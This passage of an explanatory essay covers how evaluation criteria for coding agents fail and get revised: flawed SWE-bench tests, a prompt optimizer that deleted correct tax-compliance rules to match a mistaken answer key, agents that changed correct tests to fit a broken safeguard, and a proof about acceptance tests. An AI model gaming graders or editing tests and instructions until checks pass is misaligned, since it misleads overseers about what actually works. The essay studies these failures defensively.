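Careful review before freezing reduces these faults but doesn't eliminate them. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of them.

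| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand implementation details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests demand extra behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name didn't appear in the description, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. In another, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once. The description mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three.

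The 59.4% covers only problems that o3 found hard. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Those 82 probably include most of the problems whose tests reject correct solutions, since a model would rarely pass such tests consistently. But an audit that starts from failures is a poor way to find tests that are too easy, so the benchmark may contain many more of those.

The faulty tests also changed what the benchmark measured. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly when the project had introduced it. A model could therefore score higher by remembering the project than by being better at programming.

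OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

### A mistaken answer key

A wrong criterion does more damage when an agent optimizes for it. Wahi, whose PROCTOR system rewrites agents' instructions to raise their scores, describes a legal compliance case in which a program turned human contract reviewers' decisions into an answer key. The program looked for a particular piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, it labelled the contract clause acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. As a result, the key marked an agreement as compliant even though it lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required.

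The error then spread to the agent's instructions:

1. The agent correctly reported that the tax clauses were missing.
2. The grader compared this report with the answer key and counted it as a false alarm.
3. The optimizing system treated the correct report as the failure it had to fix.
4. It deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions, which brought the agent into agreement with the key.

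Wahi doesn't say how many labels were wrong or how far the score rose. Locking the answer key would not have helped, because the optimizer changed only the instructions, which it was supposed to change. Hidden cases would have exposed the problem only if their labels had come from another source, and a ratchet on labelled examples would have kept the wrong labels in place.

The reviewer's comment contradicted the label, so the best protection would have been to compare labels with comments before freezing the key. Before accepting a new rule, Wahi asks whether it would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. Applying the same test to deletions could also have helped. The deleted tax rules would have passed it, because tax law doesn't depend on which contracts are in the suite.

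The way a grader handles errors can also act as an unrecognized criterion. In an early prototype, Wahi's optimizer replaced the whole scoring guide of a model that rated code with a placeholder. The model stopped producing usable ratings, and the harness recorded each missing rating as 3 out of 5. With these defaults, the average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the harness selected the broken instructions. A developer could have found this fault in advance by testing the grader on an empty response.

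### People discover their criteria while judging

A deeper objection to early freezing is that people often don't know what they want until they see some results. Shankar and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) and called it criteria drift. Nine experienced developers used EvalGen to evaluate a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes several automatic checks for each one, and keeps the checks that best match the user's own grades.

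Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they had already chosen. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. Participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading. One suggested that everybody should have to review at least 20 examples first.

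This was a small study, and the participants had little time for repeated revisions. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have made the criteria stable, because participants changed them to suit the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they read more students' work, then marking the earlier work again.

It's unclear how much of this drift is learning. The two participants who moved from "all" to "most" may have realized that their first rule was unreasonable, or they may have relaxed it to match what the model could manage. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same question about experts, lay users and language models. Some of the human participants' concerns became less common once they were reviewing outputs, possibly because concrete examples had narrowed their attention. This is a serious risk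 for a developer supervising an agent, because criteria that adapt to whatever the agent produces don't constrain it.

Drift can also make criteria stricter. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) revises grading criteria while a model is training. The later criteria often included evidence and practicality, and some penalized answers that listed too much. Other researchers treat drift as normal. *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for instructors who check AI-written feedback on programming, is designed to make criteria easy to edit and to help users find ones that overlap or conflict.

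### Updating the specification from the code

Another reason some engineers object to early freezing is that working code contains many details nobody wrote down, so they want to correct the specification as they learn from the code.

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a team that corrected its specification before freezing it. The team wanted to make a large change to a program of 717,000 lines that lacked adequate tests. An agent wrote the specification, then compared it with the code in 14 separate sessions. The team estimates that this led to about 85 corrections, and the number of files the specification listed as affected rose from 110 to 160. The agent found nothing to correct in the last session, so the team froze the specification and used it for the rest of the project. The finished change covered 189 files, which suggests that the frozen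 specification still missed some.

Code is good evidence of how a program works, such as which files depend on which, but much weaker evidence of what it should do. If someone updates the web shop's specification from the original paging function, the specification will wrongly give two pages for 45 products.

*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) gives a real example of this problem. Its system derives questions and reference answers from existing code, has a model answer the questions using only the specification, and revises the specification where the answers differ. One requirement correctly described what happened when a user left a program, but the reference answer was wrong because it overlooked a special case in the code. As with the tax rules, the system changed the correct requirement to match the faulty reference. Its measure of agreement improved as a result.

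### Freezing for a round

These objections are strong against freezing criteria permanently but much weaker against freezing them for one round, because the developer can use what people have learned to revise them afterward. The first round can be very short, perhaps long enough to produce 20 outputs for someone to grade. Later rounds can be longer as the criteria need fewer corrections.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, test a related design in a system that improves an agent's harness. It revises the criteria for diagnosing problems in every round but never changes the measure of success:

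1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system looks for behaviour that recurs in failed attempts. It turns this behaviour into new diagnostic criteria.
2. A model judges each attempt against the new and old criteria without knowing whether the attempt succeeded.
3. The system ranks the criteria by how well they explain current failures, and uses the top ten to propose up to three changes to the harness.
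4. It accepts at most one change, and only if the agent's average score on separate validation tasks rises by more than a set margin.

On a third set of tasks, which the system never used for improvement, the average success rate rose from 44.2% to 53.7% with one small model and from 24.5% to 38.0% with another. The best competing methods reached 49.2% and 32.7%. The methods differ in many ways, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of revising the criteria. The design is still sensible to copy, because a bad diagnostic criterion can waste effort but can't by itself get a harmful change accepted.

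### Agents that update tests

Revising a criterion usually means updating its tests, and agents can do much of this work. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) collected 509 cases in which a change to a Java project had made existing tests fail. The agent received the new code and the old tests, and had to update the tests without changing the code. Google's Gemini CLI succeeded in 74.6% of cases and Claude Code in 74.4%, using models from earlier in 2026.

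Success meant that the updated test passed on the new code. That criterion is reasonable for the benchmark because the project's developers had already accepted the change. In a live project, the new code might contain a bug, and an agent following the same instructions would write a test that passes only if the bug is present. The agents that Liang and colleagues studied made this mistake when they changed correct tests to match a broken safeguard. Someone therefore has to confirm that a requirement has changed before an agent updates the test for it.

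The benchmark also has 746 tasks in which agents write tests for new behaviour. A successful test passes on the new code and fails on the old. The best agents managed this 77.5% of the time. Between 17% and 20% of the agents' tests passed on both versions, so they did not check what had changed. Developers can easily find such tests by running each new test on the old code.

Outdated tests are harder to find when they still pass. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 314 changes from ten Java projects and asked them to identify which tests needed attention. One change altered how a library laid out web pages, but an existing test removed all line breaks before comparing the result, so the test kept passing.

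The researchers measured the agents with an F1 score, which is high only if an agent finds most of the relevant tests and raises few false alarms. Overall scores were between 45.7% and 49.4%, but the average for outdated tests that still passed was about 36%. The agents mostly ran the tests and repaired those that failed. If every test cites the clause it checks, as in Rehan's method, a developer who revises a clause can list all its tests, including those that still pass.

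### Requirements that arrive as revisions

The agent also has to know which requirements are current, because in a long conversation a later message may have replaced an early request. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents different message histories that led to the same final requirements. One stated the requirements once. The other four repeated them, delivered them in parts, replaced an old rule, or cancelled a temporary one.

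The study tested seven models in two harnesses on five tasks. Agents saw the complete history before starting work. The average success rate was 78.8% when the requirements appeared once and 78.7% across the other four histories. But of the 100 runs that succeeded when the requirements appeared once and had matching results for all four other histories, 35 had at least one matching run that failed.

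This is weak evidence that revisions confuse agents. Failures were most common with simple repetition, at 19, compared with 13 for cancellation, 11 for delivery in parts and eight for replacement. Chance could explain many of them. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, whatever the history, has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of failing at least one of four further runs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that runs vary by chance and don't claim that revisions caused the failures.

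They suggest giving the agent a ledger that lists each requirement and whether it is active, replaced or cancelled, but they haven't tested this. A spec file with a version number serves much the same purpose. If the agent receives only the current version, it doesn't have to reconstruct the requirements from old messages.

### A procedure for revising a criterion

A developer needs a way to correct criteria that doesn't let the agent choose its own. Suppose version 3 of the web shop's spec file contains these checks for a product delivered on 1 March:

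| Check | Date of return request | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 30 March | Accept |
| R2 | 31 March | Refuse |
| R3 | 1 April | Refuse |

The shop's policy allows returns "within 30 days of delivery", and 31 March is 30 days after 1 March, so R2 is wrong. Its author probably counted the day of delivery as the first day. The developer can correct R2 in four steps.

**The agent files an objection with evidence.** It marks R2 as blocked and writes an entry in a separate file:

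```json
{
  "criterion": "R2",
  "spec_version": 3,
  "objection": "R2 refuses a return that the policy allows",
  "evidence": [
    "Returns policy: 'within 30 days of delivery'",
    "31 March is 30 days after 1 March"
  ],
  "proposed_change": "Accept the return on 31 March"
}
```

The evidence should come from outside the agent's work. The agent failing R2 would not be enough, since bad code also fails tests.

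**Someone else decides.** This should be a person who knows what the policy means, such as the shop's owner. The owner might agree, or might explain that the day of delivery does count, in which case R2 stays and the policy needs clearer wording. The decision goes in a file the agent can't edit. Until then, R2 stays frozen and the agent can work on other criteria.

**The version number changes.** If the owner agrees, version 4 requires the shop to accept the return on 31 March, and a new round begins. The developer keeps version 3, records the reason for the change, and checks whether any hidden tests contain the same mistake.

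**The grader scores earlier work again.** Suppose the agent has written three versions of the code:

| Code | Rule it applies | Score under version 3 | Score under version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Accept if fewer than 30 days have passed | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Tuesday | Accept if no more than 30 days have passed | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Wednesday | Accept if no more than 31 days have passed | 1/3 | 2/3 |

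Under version 3, a harness that kept the best score would have chosen Monday's code over Tuesday's, which is the only correct one. Comparing scores from different versions would also be misleading, because Monday's code scored 3/3 under version 3 and Tuesday's scores 3/3 under version 4. The formula for separating changes in the work from changes in the criteria gives

3/3 − 3/3 = [3/3 − 2/3] + [2/3 − 3/3].

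The first bracket shows that the work improved by a third, and the second that Monday's code lost a third when the developer corrected the criterion. If Monday's code is already in use, the shop should also look for customers whose returns it wrongly refused.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used a similar division of labour. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and agents investigated them by running tests and studying failed attempts. A researcher then made the final judgment and classed 200 as broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review with agents.

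The procedure can also miss tests that are too easy, because an agent has a reason to object to a test it can't pass but little reason to report a lax one. If developers act only on agents' objections, the criteria could become looser over time even if every decision is correct. Each revision should therefore include a search for missing criteria, perhaps by a fresh session that tries to write faulty code that passes.

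### Why no automatic acceptance test is always right

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test meant to replace these human decisions can be perfect in the general case.

They treat the current agent as a program, p, and a proposed replacement as another program, q. The true score of a program is

J(p) = 1 if p stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and J(p) = 0 otherwise.

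The replacement is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). An acceptance test, V, examines both programs and must always finish and return "accept" or "reject". It can err by accepting a replacement that is not an improvement or by rejecting one that is.

Let p be a program that always outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. For any V, there is a program q that does the following:

1. It runs V on p and on q's own code.
2. If the answer is "accept", it outputs 0.
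3. If the answer is "reject", it outputs 1.

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0, so V has accepted a replacement that is no better than p. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1, so V has rejected a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can use its own code like this.

The proof also works for other scores, as long as they depend only on what a program does and some program can score higher than another. It rules out only a test that never accepts a bad update and never misses a good one. A test can avoid the first error by rejecting everything, or the second by accepting everything. Adding randomness doesn't help. If a random test were right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs, another program could work through all the test's possible random choices and pick the more likely answer. That program would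 always be right, which the proof rules out.

Hiding the test makes the program q harder for an agent to write, so it can be a useful defence. This defence becomes weaker if the agent can learn to predict the test from past decisions. Hiding the test also doesn't restore the guarantee, because q exists whether or not anybody can find it.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem, a classic limit on what programs can determine about other programs. The result covers the worst case, so it doesn't mean that ordinary agents will write programs like q or that automatic tests are useless. It also doesn't apply to a test that consults a person, although people make mistakes too.

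A guarantee becomes possible if the developer limits the number of proposals, the time allowed to generate each one and the time each program may run. The acceptance test can then run every proposal up to the time limit and choose one that scores higher than the current program. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the whole acceptance test inside itself and would exceed its own time limit. Most real test suites have time limits, so they meet part of this condition.

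However, the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but takes too long on all of them, so its measured score is 0. An update makes it fast on one task and breaks another, which raises the measured score to 1 but leaves only nine tasks the program can solve. After five such updates, the measured score is 5 and the program can solve only five of the ten tasks. The acceptance test measured the score correctly each time, and none of the updates involved deception.

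Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the time limit fixed for routine updates and occasionally rescoring the program with a longer one. In this example, a longer limit would reveal the loss after the first update. They do not say how quickly the measured and true scores could diverge if an agent adapted to the schedule of these longer checks.
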